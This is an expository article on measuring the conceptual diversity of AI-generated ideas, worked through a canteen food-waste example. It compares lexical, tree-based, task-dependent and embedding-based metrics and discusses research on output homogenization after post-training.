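# Measuring conceptual diversity in AI-generated ideas beyond surface text overlap

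## Deciding what counts as the same idea

An idea pool is a set of ideas that answer one question, such as the notes from a brainstorming meeting, a class's project proposals, or two hundred suggestions from a language model. Its conceptual diversity is how many different approaches it contains and how evenly the ideas are spread across them. People who generate ideas in bulk usually care more about this diversity than about the number of ideas, since the tenth version of an approach adds little to the first nine. But approaches are hard to count, because people can describe the same one in entirely different words or propose different things in mostly the same words.

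Take six suggestions for cutting food waste in a canteen:

1. "An app weighs each tray and charges diners for leftovers."
2. "Anyone who returns a full plate pays a small fine."
3. "An app weighs each tray and sends leftovers to a food bank."
4. "Cooks prepare only what guests ordered the day before."
5. "Diners book meals ahead so the kitchen cooks to demand."
6. "Unsold portions go to a nearby shelter each evening."

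These six sentences naturally read as three ideas. Suggestions 1 and 2 make waste cost the diner money, 3 and 6 pass surplus food to people who need it, and 4 and 5 help the kitchen judge how much to cook. Other counts are defensible, and this ambiguity causes most of the difficulty in measuring diversity.

The count of three approaches describes the whole pool, while novelty and quality describe single ideas. Removing suggestions 4 and 5 would take one approach out of the pool, even though the other four suggestions would be unchanged. *Metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness* (Shah, Vargas-Hernandez and Smith, 2003) makes this distinction for engineering design. It scores novelty (how unusual an idea is) and quality (how feasible it is and how well it meets the specification) for each idea, and variety and quantity for a whole session. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*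 (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) also treats novelty and value as requirements for a single creative idea. Fifty research proposals could each meet both requirements and still all propose the same thing. A bad idea can also differ from the others in the pool. Suggestion 3 sends half-eaten lunches to a food bank, which would probably refuse them, but that doesn't change how many approaches the pool contains.

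Shah and colleagues analysed a student contest in which equally novel designs performed very differently. The 46 entries were vehicles powered by compressed air. The researchers scored each feature by its rarity, as $10(T-C)/T$, where $T$ is the number of entries and $C$ the number that share the feature. Jet propulsion, which 26 vehicles used, scored 4.35; travel on water, which two used, scored 9.56. A device that worked like a catapult and one that worked by a small explosion tied for the highest overall novelty, at 8.46, but the catapult covered 200 feet and the other less than four.

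### Why separate runs of a model repeat each other

Homogenization is a rise in similarity between the outputs of different people or sessions when they use AI. Individual users may be unable to see it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT users individually produced more ideas, but the group's ideas grew more alike because the model proposed similar things to different users. Identifying a rise also requires a baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that a similarity score without one does not measure homogeneity, since answers to the same question will resemble each other to some extent whoever writes them.

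A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A random draw then picks the next token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Two settings control the draw. The temperature $T$ enters the probability of token $i$ as

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

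so a low temperature concentrates the draw on the favourites and a high one flattens the odds. The second setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. Researchers who study repetition typically send one prompt many times and compare the results. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. Of the 750 answers, 604 compared time to a river. Random draws over tokens had varied the sentences much more than the comparison.

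Part of the explanation is how developers build assistants. They first train a base model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, continues with preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers, and ends with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models through these stages, drawing 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. They measured diversity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In the models that reason step by step, fine-tuning alone removed 62% of the base model's diversity. In the models that answer directly,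 fine-tuning removed 38% and preference optimization another 23%. Both lines of models ended with little more than a third of the base model's diversity.

On prompts for short fiction, the step-by-step models' score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while their embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a reader who judged by wording would have called the trained models more diverse. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports a similar loss without relying on embeddings for the comparison. An LLM judge (a language model that rates or labels texts) tagged stories by attributes such as genre, location and narrative structure, and the tags varied substantially less for instruction-tuned models than for their base models.

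Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping because it came from base models' wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following formatting instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems.

Researchers still dispute whether post-training causes the narrowing or merely exposes it. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated subjects that taught it only the format. When asked for metaphors about time, the model still favoured rivers. They then added one training example that answered the test prompt by comparing time to a sandwich. The model did not adopt the comparison, and 48% of its new metaphors were still rivers. Five to seven copies of an implausible example were enough to shift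 the model's output, so fine-tuning can introduce an idea through repetition, but the preference for rivers evidently came from the base model. This is compatible with the large losses in Olmo 3 if such preferences are weak in base models and post-training strengthens them, with the amount and stage depending on the training data.

### Four levels at which ideas can match

The fiction result, with its fresh wording and familiar content, raises the question of where to look for sameness. Two ideas can match in their wording. They can match in implementation, meaning the devices, materials and procedures they use. They can match in mechanism, the way the idea is supposed to achieve its purpose. And they can match in framing, which is what the idea takes the problem to be, including the cause it blames and the kind of remedy it considers. (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *StructSim*,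 use a related division into purpose, mechanism and implementation.)

The first three levels come apart easily in the canteen pool:

| Pair | Shared words | Implementation | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | seven, including "app", "weighs" and "tray" | same app | different |
| 1 and 2 | none | different | same: charge for waste |
| 3 and 6 | "to", "a" and "each" | different | same: give surplus away |
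| 4 and 5 | "the" and "cooks" | nearly the same | same: cook to order |

Suggestions 1 and 3 have the most similar wording but different mechanisms. Suggestions 4 and 5 are close to paraphrases, yet the only words they share are "the" and "cooks", and "cooks" is a noun in one and a verb in the other. The number of distinct ideas in the pool therefore depends on how they are compared. There are six by wording and four by implementation, if the app in 1 and 3 counts once and advance orders and advance bookings count as one procedure. There are three by mechanism, and two if the only distinction is between preventing surplus and finding a use for it.

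Framing concerns what a pool of ideas leaves out as much as what it contains. In *Framing*, a paper on political communication, Entman (1993) describes a frame as a selection that makes some aspects of a situation prominent and so promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example of omission is the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War. News coverage weighed war now against sanctions now with war probably later, and hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. The two camps disagreed sharply but shared a frame. Entman notes that texts can have one framing at one level of analysis and competing framings at another.

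The six canteen suggestions can be counted as three framings or as one. Suggestions 1 and 2 attribute the waste to diners who take too much, 4 and 5 attribute it to a kitchen that has to guess, and 3 and 6 assign no blame and propose uses for the surplus. More broadly, all six share one framing, because they treat waste as a matter of how much food there is, who pays for it and where it goes. None of them addresses whether the food is any good. If diners are leaving the stew because it is bad, fining them for leaving it doesn't address the cause. Sorting the six suggestions more carefully won't reveal this omission. Someone has to find it by talking to the diners or by comparing the pool with one from another source.

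### Scoring variety by level

Engineers worked on this problem well before language models could generate ideas. Shah and colleagues wanted to know whether idea-generation techniques help designers, so they needed a score for how widely designers had searched during a session. Their score gave differences of principle between ideas more weight than differences of detail.

The scorer first breaks the design problem into functions, such as collecting a ball and moving the device around. For each function the scorer then sorts the ideas into a tree. The top level separates ideas that rely on different physical principles. Below it come different working principles within one physical principle, then different embodiments, then details such as a dimension. A branch earns 10, 6, 3 or 1 points according to its level, and a level with only one branch earns nothing, because it shows no variety. The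 score for $n$ ideas is

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j f_j \sum_{k=1}^{4} S_k b_k,$$

where $f_j$ is the importance of function $j$, $S_k$ the points for level $k$ and $b_k$ the number of branches at that level for the function in question. Eleven ideas for a single function, with two branches at the top and then five, six and four, score $(20+30+18+4)/11$, or about 6.5.

In one of their examples, two students each sketched six devices for gathering golf balls, so a count of ideas would have ranked them equal. The first student's devices all scooped the balls with some kind of shovel and drove on wheels. They differed in embodiment and detail, and the set scored 2.6. The second student's devices used four physical principles for picking up the balls and two for moving around, and the set scored 8.7.

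The canteen pool involves little physics, but Shah and colleagues let scorers drop levels that do not fit. If mechanisms count as working principles and implementations as embodiments, the three mechanisms earn 18 points. The tree forks again under charging (by weight, or a flat fine) and under giving food away (the app and the food bank, or the evening run to the shelter). These four branches add 12 points. Suggestions 4 and 5 add no fork. Dividing the total of 30 points by six ideas gives a score of 5. Six different ways of charging diners would score 3, and six unrelated mechanisms would score 6.

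Shah and colleagues chose the points in their variety score so that separation at a higher level would always earn more. This holds for equal numbers of branches, but four working principles under a single physical principle earn 24 points, while two physical principles with no further branching below them earn 20. The formula also doesn't measure how evenly ideas are spread across branches. A pool of 98 fines, one booking scheme and one donation scheme has the same three top branches as a pool divided evenly among them, though few people would call the two equally diverse. In *Refined metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness*, Nelson, Wilson and colleagues (2009) reported flaws in the variety score and proposed a replacement that keeps the tree.

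The definitions cause more trouble than the arithmetic. In *Is There Too Much Variety in the Execution of the Variety Metric?*, Ramachandran, Miller and colleagues (2018) found that 20 of 25 papers using scores of this kind gave neither definitions nor examples of the physical and working principles in their study. The team themselves could not settle whether the type of motion or the type of power was the physical principle for one design problem, so they scored 934 student ideas both ways, using Nelson and colleagues' version of the metric. The two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly (an intraclass correlation of 0.934, where 1 is complete agreement).

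The score hardly changed when the scorer swapped the top two levels, which Ramachandran and colleagues took as a reason to doubt that it rewards differences at the more abstract level. Their reading seems better than taking the result as a sign of robustness, even if it rests on a single design problem, because a score that hardly changes under this swap is poor evidence that a pool contains different principles.

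Shah and colleagues raised the question of when two ideas are different enough to count separately, but did not settle it. For quantity, they counted whatever a participant wrote down separately and left the differences between ideas to the variety score. But drawing the tree used to score variety requires deciding at every fork whether ideas are different enough to separate. *Axiom-based aggregation functions for calculating variety, novelty, quality and quantity*, a later critique of the four measures, still lists the lack of a clear method for making this decision among the unsolved problems.

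### How the task changes the answer

A tree with fixed levels suits engineers, who mostly want differences of principle. Someone who asks for a love poem wants something else, and someone who asks for the date of a battle wants no variety at all. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, which the team revised in April 2026, build their framework on this observation. They start from functional diversity, which is whether a user would see two responses as meaningfully different, and argue that what makes a difference meaningful varies with the kind of request. Their taxonomy has eight kinds:

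| Kind of task | Example | What makes two responses different |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing; they should agree |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | A different correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | A different option |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | A different solution strategy |
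| Open-ended problem or design | Design a comfortable, low-energy room | A different solution strategy |
| Factual enquiry | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | A different factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Different creative elements, such as genre or tone |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | A different view |

Two solutions of $2^8 = 4^x$ count as different if one rewrites both sides in base 2 and the other takes logarithms, although both must end at $x = 4$. The canteen question is an open-ended problem. Jain and colleagues give the example of fixing a loose door knob without a suitable screwdriver, where one response grips the screw head with pliers and the other holds the knob in place with a rubber band.

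They tested the taxonomy with 22 annotators, who judged 105 pairs of responses as "same" or "different". Half the annotators saw the definition for the relevant kind of task, and half relied on their own sense of a meaningful difference. The majority verdicts of the two halves correlated at 0.90, so the definitions seem to capture distinctions that people draw unprompted. LLM judges given the definitions correlated with the unaided annotators at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for a simple count of shared vocabulary. The gap was wider on the open-ended problems, where the judges reached 0.83 to 1.00, embeddings 0.66 and vocabulary 0.46. That comparison rests on 15 pairs, and all the responses in the study were fairly short and came from GPT-4o, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact correlations. The annotators' verdicts on the mathematical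 problems are missing because several annotators could not follow the mathematics.

A diversity score that uses the wrong definition of sameness can count errors as a gain. When Jain and colleagues used higher temperatures or a generic request for different responses, models gave on average about two different answers to questions with only one correct answer. On mathematical problems, the generic request did not produce different strategies, but explicitly asking for a different strategy produced two or three. The definition also affects conclusions about post-training. In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues found that functional diversity does not necessarily collapse during alignment training, whereas the embedding scores for Olmo 3 suggest a greater loss of diversity.

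To count ideas, they link every pair of responses that the judge calls the same and count the resulting clusters. This is simple, but one wrong link can merge two distinct ideas. Suppose a judge calls suggestions 1 and 3 the same because of the tray-weighing app. Suggestion 2 is already linked to 1, and 6 to 3, so charging and giving away merge into one cluster of four, and the canteen pool drops from three ideas to two.

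The taxonomy also doesn't specify how finely to compare ideas. For open-ended problems, the judge's instructions treat two responses as equivalent if they have the same answer and the same strategy, but a charge by weight and a flat fine could be judged equivalent or different under that rule. The right judgment depends on what the user needs to decide. A canteen manager who has not yet chosen a direction can treat suggestions 1 and 2 as one option, but a manager who has already decided to charge for waste must choose between them and so needs them counted as different ideas.

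## Measuring overlap in wording

Wording is the easiest of the four levels to measure. A program can count the words that two texts share and get the same answer every time, and its user has to make only small decisions, such as whether to treat "a" and "an" as the same word. Scores based on wording, called lexical measures, have received more attention than any other way of measuring diversity, according to *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026). *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into two families. One compares texts in pairs and averages the results. The other joins the whole collection into a single text and measures how much of it is repetition.

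### Comparing texts in pairs

The simplest pairwise score is Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words found in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Suggestions 1 and 3 in the canteen pool share seven words ("an", "app", "weighs", "each", "tray", "and" and "leftovers"). Together they contain 15 distinct words, so their overlap is 7/15, or 0.47. Suggestions 1 and 2 share no words and score 0, although both make diners pay for waste.

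ROUGE-L, originally a score for comparing automatic summaries with human ones, also takes word order into account. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$, the usual form of the score is $2L/(m+n)$. Suggestions 4 and 5 share "cooks" and "the", but in opposite orders, so $L$ is 1.

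| Pair | Jaccard | ROUGE-L | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.47 | 0.64 | different |
| 3 and 6 | 0.17 | 0.19 | same |
| 4 and 5 | 0.12 | 0.11 | same |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | same |

The highest-scoring pair is the only one in the table with different mechanisms. Changing the cut-off for "similar" doesn't help, because any cut-off low enough to group 4 with 5 also groups 1 with 3, and grouping 1 with 2 requires a cut-off of zero, which groups everything.

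A whole pool can be scored by averaging the similarity between pairs of its texts. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) define an essay's homogenization score as its average similarity to the other essays on the same topic. ROUGE-L is one of their two similarity measures.

Self-BLEU gives more weight to shared phrases. BLEU began as a score for machine translation. It takes the share $p_n$ of a text's $n$-word sequences, or n-grams, that also occur in a reference text, and combines the shares as

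$$\text{BLEU}=b\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $b$ is a penalty that falls below 1 when the text is shorter than the reference. Self-BLEU uses the other texts in the pool as references and averages the results, so a high value means low diversity. For suggestion 1 against suggestion 3, the four shares are 7/10, 5/9, 4/8 and 3/7 and the penalty is 0.82, which gives 0.44. No other pair has even three consecutive words in common, so in the basic version of the score every other comparison gives 0. The average over the pool is about 0.03, as if the six suggestions hardly repeated each other.

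### Measuring the vocabulary of a text or a pool

The second family starts from the type-token ratio, which is the number of distinct words in a text divided by its total number of words. Distinct-n does the same for n-grams:

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

The canteen pool has 44 distinct words out of 60, a type-token ratio of 0.73. These scores are misleading for the same pairs as before. Suggestions 1 and 2 share a mechanism but score 0.95 for single words and 1 for two-word sequences. Suggestions 1 and 3 have different mechanisms but score only 0.68 and 0.75.

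The compression ratio needs no choice of $n$. A program such as gzip shortens a file by replacing a repeated string with a reference to its earlier occurrence, so a repetitive collection shrinks more. Shaib and colleagues calculate

$$\text{CR}=\frac{\text{size of the original text}}{\text{size of the compressed text}},$$

where a higher value means more repetition. Some papers read the scale the other way round. *SPA* (2026), which uses the ratio to compare rewritten training texts, treats lower values as more redundant, so a bare figure means little without the formula.

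Studies use "lexical diversity" both for the vocabulary of one text and for variety across a collection, and one can rise while the other falls. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, gave the same essay question to 240 people and to four versions of ChatGPT, 30 times each. They scored every essay separately, and ChatGPT's essays were more diverse on all six measures. Padmakumar and He pooled the essays from each arm of a writing experiment. The pool written with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, had a smaller share of distinct n-grams than the pool people wrote alone. These results are compatible, because thirty copies of one richly worded essay would each score well but form a very repetitive collection. A wider vocabulary also does not imply a wider range of ideas. In one comparison of admissions essays, the vocabulary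 widened while the ideas converged.

The length of the n-gram also matters, because a model can increase repeated phrases while barely changing vocabulary. In Padmakumar and He's pools, the share of distinct single words was almost the same with InstructGPT (11.5%) as without it (11.9%), but the share of five-word sequences that repeated an earlier one was 2.3% with InstructGPT and 0.9% without it.

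### Correcting for length

Longer texts get lower type-token ratios because writers keep reusing words like "the" and "to" but introduce new words less and less often. Each canteen suggestion scores at least 0.9 alone, and the six together score 0.73. Differences in length can also reverse a comparison between people and models. Shaib and colleagues compared news articles averaging 452 words with summaries of them by six models, which averaged between 55 and 133 words. Measured by compression ratio, the full-length articles looked more repetitive than five of the six sets of summaries. When they cut every text to the length of the shortest one for the same article, the journalists' texts were less repetitive than all six sets.

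The bias is more harmful when developers use such a score to select training data. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) applied an existing method that trains a model to prefer the more diverse of two stories, measuring diversity by entropy (here, how unpredictable the wording is). The preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. Requiring the two stories to be within five words of each other in length reduced the gap to about one word.

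One correction compares the observed number of distinct words with the number that chance would produce. Suppose a text consists of $C$ random draws from a vocabulary of $V$ equally likely words. A given word misses one draw with probability $(V-1)/V$ and misses all of them with that probability raised to the power $C$. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, therefore divide the number of distinct words $N$ by its expected value:

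$$\text{EAD}=\frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}.$$

If words are drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, each equally likely, a text of 100 words should contain about 95 distinct ones and a text of 1,000 words about 632. Distinct-1, the share of words that are distinct, therefore drops from 0.95 to 0.63 even though the source of the words is the same. The expectation-adjusted score, which divides the number of distinct words by the number expected, stays at about 1. Across ten methods of generating dialogue, the adjustment raised the rank correlation with crowdworkers' diversity ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another, but ten methods are too few to estimate the gain precisely. In real text, words are far from equally likely, and Liu and colleagues found that the adjusted score still fell with length on Twitter posts.

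The adjustment has almost no effect on longer n-grams in the version that *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses, which replaces $V$ with $V^n$. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, so in a pool of a few thousand words, the expected number of distinct sequences is practically equal to the total number of sequences. The adjusted score is therefore almost the same as plain distinct-2.

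The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) averages the type-token ratio over a moving window, often 50 words long. This holds length constant, but Bestgen (2025), in *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, objects that a word's influence depends on its position. With 50-word windows, the first word of a text falls in one window, while a word in the middle of a long text falls in 50. A worse problem for measuring a pool of texts is that MATTR misses most repetition between them. If two 300-word essays make the same points in the same phrases, hardly any window contains both versions, so the repetition barely affects the score. This may be why MATTR was one of only two scores that found no sign of lower diversity in the models' summaries of those news articles.

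Cutting every text to the same length is the crudest way to remove the effect of length. *SPA* discards texts under 100 words and keeps the first 100 words of the rest. An earlier review, *Measuring lexical diversity in texts* (Bestgen, 2024), found that methods which reduce texts to a common length remove the length effect, but that the scores then depend on the length chosen. Cutting can also remove the part of an idea that matters. Suggestions 1 and 3 both begin "An app weighs each tray and", and the difference between them, that one charges diners and the other feeds the hungry, appears only after those six words.

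It is better to control length when collecting the texts. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) report in *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* that giving a model detailed personas to write as added very little lexical diversity compared with stating a length limit in the prompt.

### What the scores can detect

Many of these scores are redundant. Shaib and colleagues checked how they correlated across the six models' summaries of 500 articles from each of two news datasets. The compression ratio correlated with most of the n-gram scores strongly enough to replace them. Self-BLEU and a pairwise score based on embeddings were only weakly related to the compression ratio, but the embedding score barely differed between human and model texts, and the team found it of little use. They recommend reporting the compression ratio, self-BLEU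 and self-repetition, always with the length of the texts. Self-repetition counts the number $N_i$ of other texts that contain each four-word sequence $i$ in a text, then averages $\log(1+\sum_i N_i)$ over the collection.

They also recommend a compression ratio for grammar. A program replaces every word with its part of speech and then compresses the result, which reveals grammatical patterns that repeat even when the words change. "An app that tracks waste" and "A chart that shows demand" share only the word "that", but have the same grammatical pattern. On one of the two news datasets, this score showed more differences between human and model summaries than any other score did.

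The summaries in this comparison described different articles, so the repetition among them came from habits of phrasing, not from repeated answers. Lexical measures are well suited to finding such habits and can also reveal machine-made boilerplate in training data. Shaib and colleagues compared five collections of instructions for training models. After they controlled for length, the largely model-written Unnatural Instructions had a compression ratio of 6.0, while the other four scored between 2.4 and 3.3. Gzip handles collections of this size easily, but pairwise scores do not scale as well. The team estimated that computing them for about 50,000 instructions would take between 48 and 800 hours.

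Long shared phrases are good evidence of copying, since two people rarely write the same six words in a row by accident. A reader would reasonably suspect that one of suggestions 1 and 3 began as an edit of the other, but deleting either as a duplicate would be a mistake.

### Testing form and content separately

To test what a diversity score responds to, a researcher needs sets of texts whose diversity is already known. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) introduced separate tests for diversity of form (how something is said) and of content (what is said). The three tasks used were ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and completing a three-word prompt.

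For the first test, Tevet and Berant had models generate sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and checked whether each score rose with the temperature. Distinct-n rose more reliably than human ratings, with rank correlations of 0.76, 0.89 and 0.91 on the three tasks, compared with 0.69, 0.81 and 0.79 for the human ratings. They concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text.

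In the second test, crowdworkers wrote the responses. Each worker first gave five answers that differed in content as much as possible, then picked one and rephrased it five times. When the question was what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes, a varied set included "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", while a rephrased set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Each task had 200 sets, half varied and half rephrased, and a good score should separate the two kinds.

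| Rank correlation with content diversity | Story endings | Replies | Prompt completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Best embedding-based score | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n still does better than chance here, which Tevet and Berant attribute to the fact that changing what a text says almost always changes some of its words. They then assembled a harder benchmark of about 3,000 sets by balancing the two kinds at each level of distinct-n. This selection forces the correlation for distinct-n to zero, so the first version is the better guide to how much lexical scores miss. Even the first version may exaggerate how much they miss, because the workers had instructions to vary their wording in both conditions. People who repeat an idea without such instructions probably reuse more of their words.

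A newer test suggests that how well wording overlap measures diversity depends on how well the texts are written. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) gave models a few everyday words, such as "dog", "park" and "couple", and had them write sets of four sentences containing all of them. It compared 12 diversity scores with GPT-4o's ratings, which agreed with human annotators 81% of the time on a sample of 70 pairs of sets. Self-BLEU on three-word sequences picked the set GPT-4o rated more diverse in only 48% to 53% of cases, depending on the model that wrote the sentences. Embedding-based scores did so in 72% to 81% of cases.

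Those averages combine fluent sentences with deliberate nonsense, including sentences whose words the researchers had shuffled at random. Shuffling destroys shared phrases, so self-BLEU scores the set as extremely diverse, whereas GPT-4o was instructed not to count nonsense as diversity. Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o only 28% to 40% of the time on the nonsense sets. On fluent sets it agreed 67% to 74% of the time, five to ten percentage points below the best embedding-based score. In a second task, where models explained why a statement such as "A shark interviews a fish" makes no sense, both kinds of score agreed with GPT-4o 77% of the time. Current models write fluently, so the results on fluent text are more relevant to a pool of AI-generated ideas.

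## Measuring similarity with embeddings

Embeddings can capture that "charge diners" and "fine them" mean much the same thing, which word counts cannot, because embeddings are lists of numbers that reflect more than the words themselves. It is hard to find out what else they reflect.

### From a text to a similarity score

An encoder is a model that turns text into an embedding. It splits the text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each. Several layers of computation then adjust each token's numbers according to the tokens around it, so "charges" gets different numbers beside "diners" than beside "phone". Finally, the encoder combines the token lists into one, often by averaging them. Each encoder produces a final list of fixed length, however long the text is. A small encoder called MiniLM produces 384 numbers, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536.

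Developers typically train encoders on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, until the embeddings of those pairs are closer than those of unrelated texts. Two texts therefore count as similar when they share whatever the training pairs had in common. That usually includes the subject and can include tone, format and vocabulary, but it rarely includes the mechanism by which a proposal works.

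Cosine similarity compares two embeddings $a$ and $b$ by the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers, which roughly tracked tray-weighing technology, charging people and giving food away. (Real embeddings have no such labels.) Canteen suggestion 1, the app that charges for leftovers, might get (3, 2, 0). Suggestion 2, the fine, might get (0, 2, 0), and suggestion 3, the app that sends leftovers to a food bank, might get (3, 0, 2). For suggestions 1 and 3, the numerator is 9 and each length is $\sqrt{13}$, so the similarity is 9/13, or 0.69. For suggestions 1 and 2, it is $4/(2\sqrt{13})$, or 0.55, so the two apps score as more similar than the two suggestions that charge people.

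Suppose a second encoder gives technology a third of the weight, so that suggestions 1 and 3 become (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). The two apps now score 0.20 and the two charges 0.89, although the ideas themselves have not changed.

The usual score for a pool of ideas is the average cosine similarity over all pairs, or one minus that average (the mean pairwise distance). In the example, suggestions 2 and 3 have a similarity of 0 under both encoders, and the average similarity changes only from 0.42 to 0.36 between encoders. The pool score would hardly show that the encoders group the ideas differently.

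Mean pairwise distance responds to large differences in content. Su and colleagues tested it on pools of 1,000 short texts, starting with news alone and then mixing in other sources. The distance rose from 0.812 to 0.917 with abstracts of scientific papers, to 0.941 with text from GitHub, and to 0.952 with text from YouTube. But these sources differ in subject and genre, and those differences are much larger than the difference between two ways of reducing food waste.

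### What counts as a high score

A cosine similarity of 0.8 has no fixed meaning, because scores depend on the prompt as well as the ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that with text-embedding-3-small, two model answers to different prompts typically score about 0.11, while two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas typically score about 0.70. Most of that increase comes from sharing a prompt, since the answers then share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary. The typical score for different ideas also varied by prompt, from 0.33 to 0.81 across 15 prompts, so a cut-off that works for one prompt can fail for another.

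Changing the encoder shifts all the similarity scores. *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, a student class project by Ghods, Liu and colleagues, compared stories that people and models wrote from the same prompts. The encoders BGE and E5 gave notably higher similarities than MiniLM, although with all three, the models' stories were more similar to each other than the human ones were. The team wondered whether embeddings with more dimensions cause higher scores. The number of dimensions alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, since the cosine similarity between random vectors tends towards zero as dimensions are added. A more likely explanation is that many encoders produce embeddings that point in a narrow range of directions, with a few coordinates dominating every comparison.

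Embedding models can also cut off long texts. MiniLM uses only the first 256 tokens, or roughly 190 English words. The stories in the class project ran from 500 to 2,000 words, so MiniLM compared only their openings. BGE and E5 take in twice as much, which still leaves out the end of most of these stories. Su and colleagues' tool embeds a long text in pieces and combines the results. This includes the ending, but combining many pieces can obscure a single distinctive idea. Short proposals avoid truncation, but a bare sentence is still hard to compare with a paragraph full of product features.

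### Hidden matches and invented ones

Embeddings can give a low similarity score to ideas that are nearly the same and a high score to ideas that differ. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives an example of each from experiments on inventing fitness products. One person proposed "eating more fruits and vegetables daily to strengthen the body". Another wrote "eat plenty of fruit every day" and listed some fruits. These ideas are nearly identical, but their cosine similarity was only 0.37. A model's proposals for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app.

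As with word overlap, moving the threshold doesn't help, because any cut-off that groups the fruit ideas also groups the kettlebell with the rope. The errors also bias comparisons toward finding human ideas more diverse than a model's. A human pool looks more varied than it is because people phrase the same idea in many ways, while a model's pool looks more uniform than it is because the model describes different products in the same style.

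The score for the fruit pair is more clearly a mistake than the score for the kettlebell and the jump rope. Those are different products, but both proposals may use the same mechanism, motivating people by measuring their progress. If they do, a high similarity score would be right for someone counting mechanisms, even though the embedding would have based it on something other than the mechanism.

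Deng and colleagues also scored their pools by sorting ideas into categories. Embeddings ranked the experimental conditions in the same order, but the standardized gap between people and an unprompted model was two to three times as large. The researchers take this as a sign that embeddings exaggerate the gap. The two pairs support that interpretation, but the larger gap alone doesn't prove it, because a more sensitive measure would also produce one.

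### Separating style from content

If phrasing can change the score this much, an apparent lack of varied ideas in models' writing might be a lack of varied style. Su and colleagues show how much variety in ideas and variety in style can differ. They took about 800 essays by people and 800 by language models on the same topics, and embedded each essay with two encoders, one trained for meaning and the other to recognize writing style.

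| Mean pairwise distance | Human essays | Model essays |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder for meaning | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Encoder for style | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The model essays varied far less in style but, by this measure, just as much in meaning. This does not establish that the models had as many ideas. A mean distance of 0.825 is an average cosine of only 0.175, which suggests that most pairs were essays on different topics. If so, most of the variety came from the topics, which were the same in both pools. We can infer little from the result about how much the answers to any single question varied.

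Ghods and colleagues turn the point about style into a general objection. Most studies of semantic diversity, they argue, use some version of one measure, which they call embedding dispersion:

$$\text{ED}=1-\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(z_i,z_j),$$

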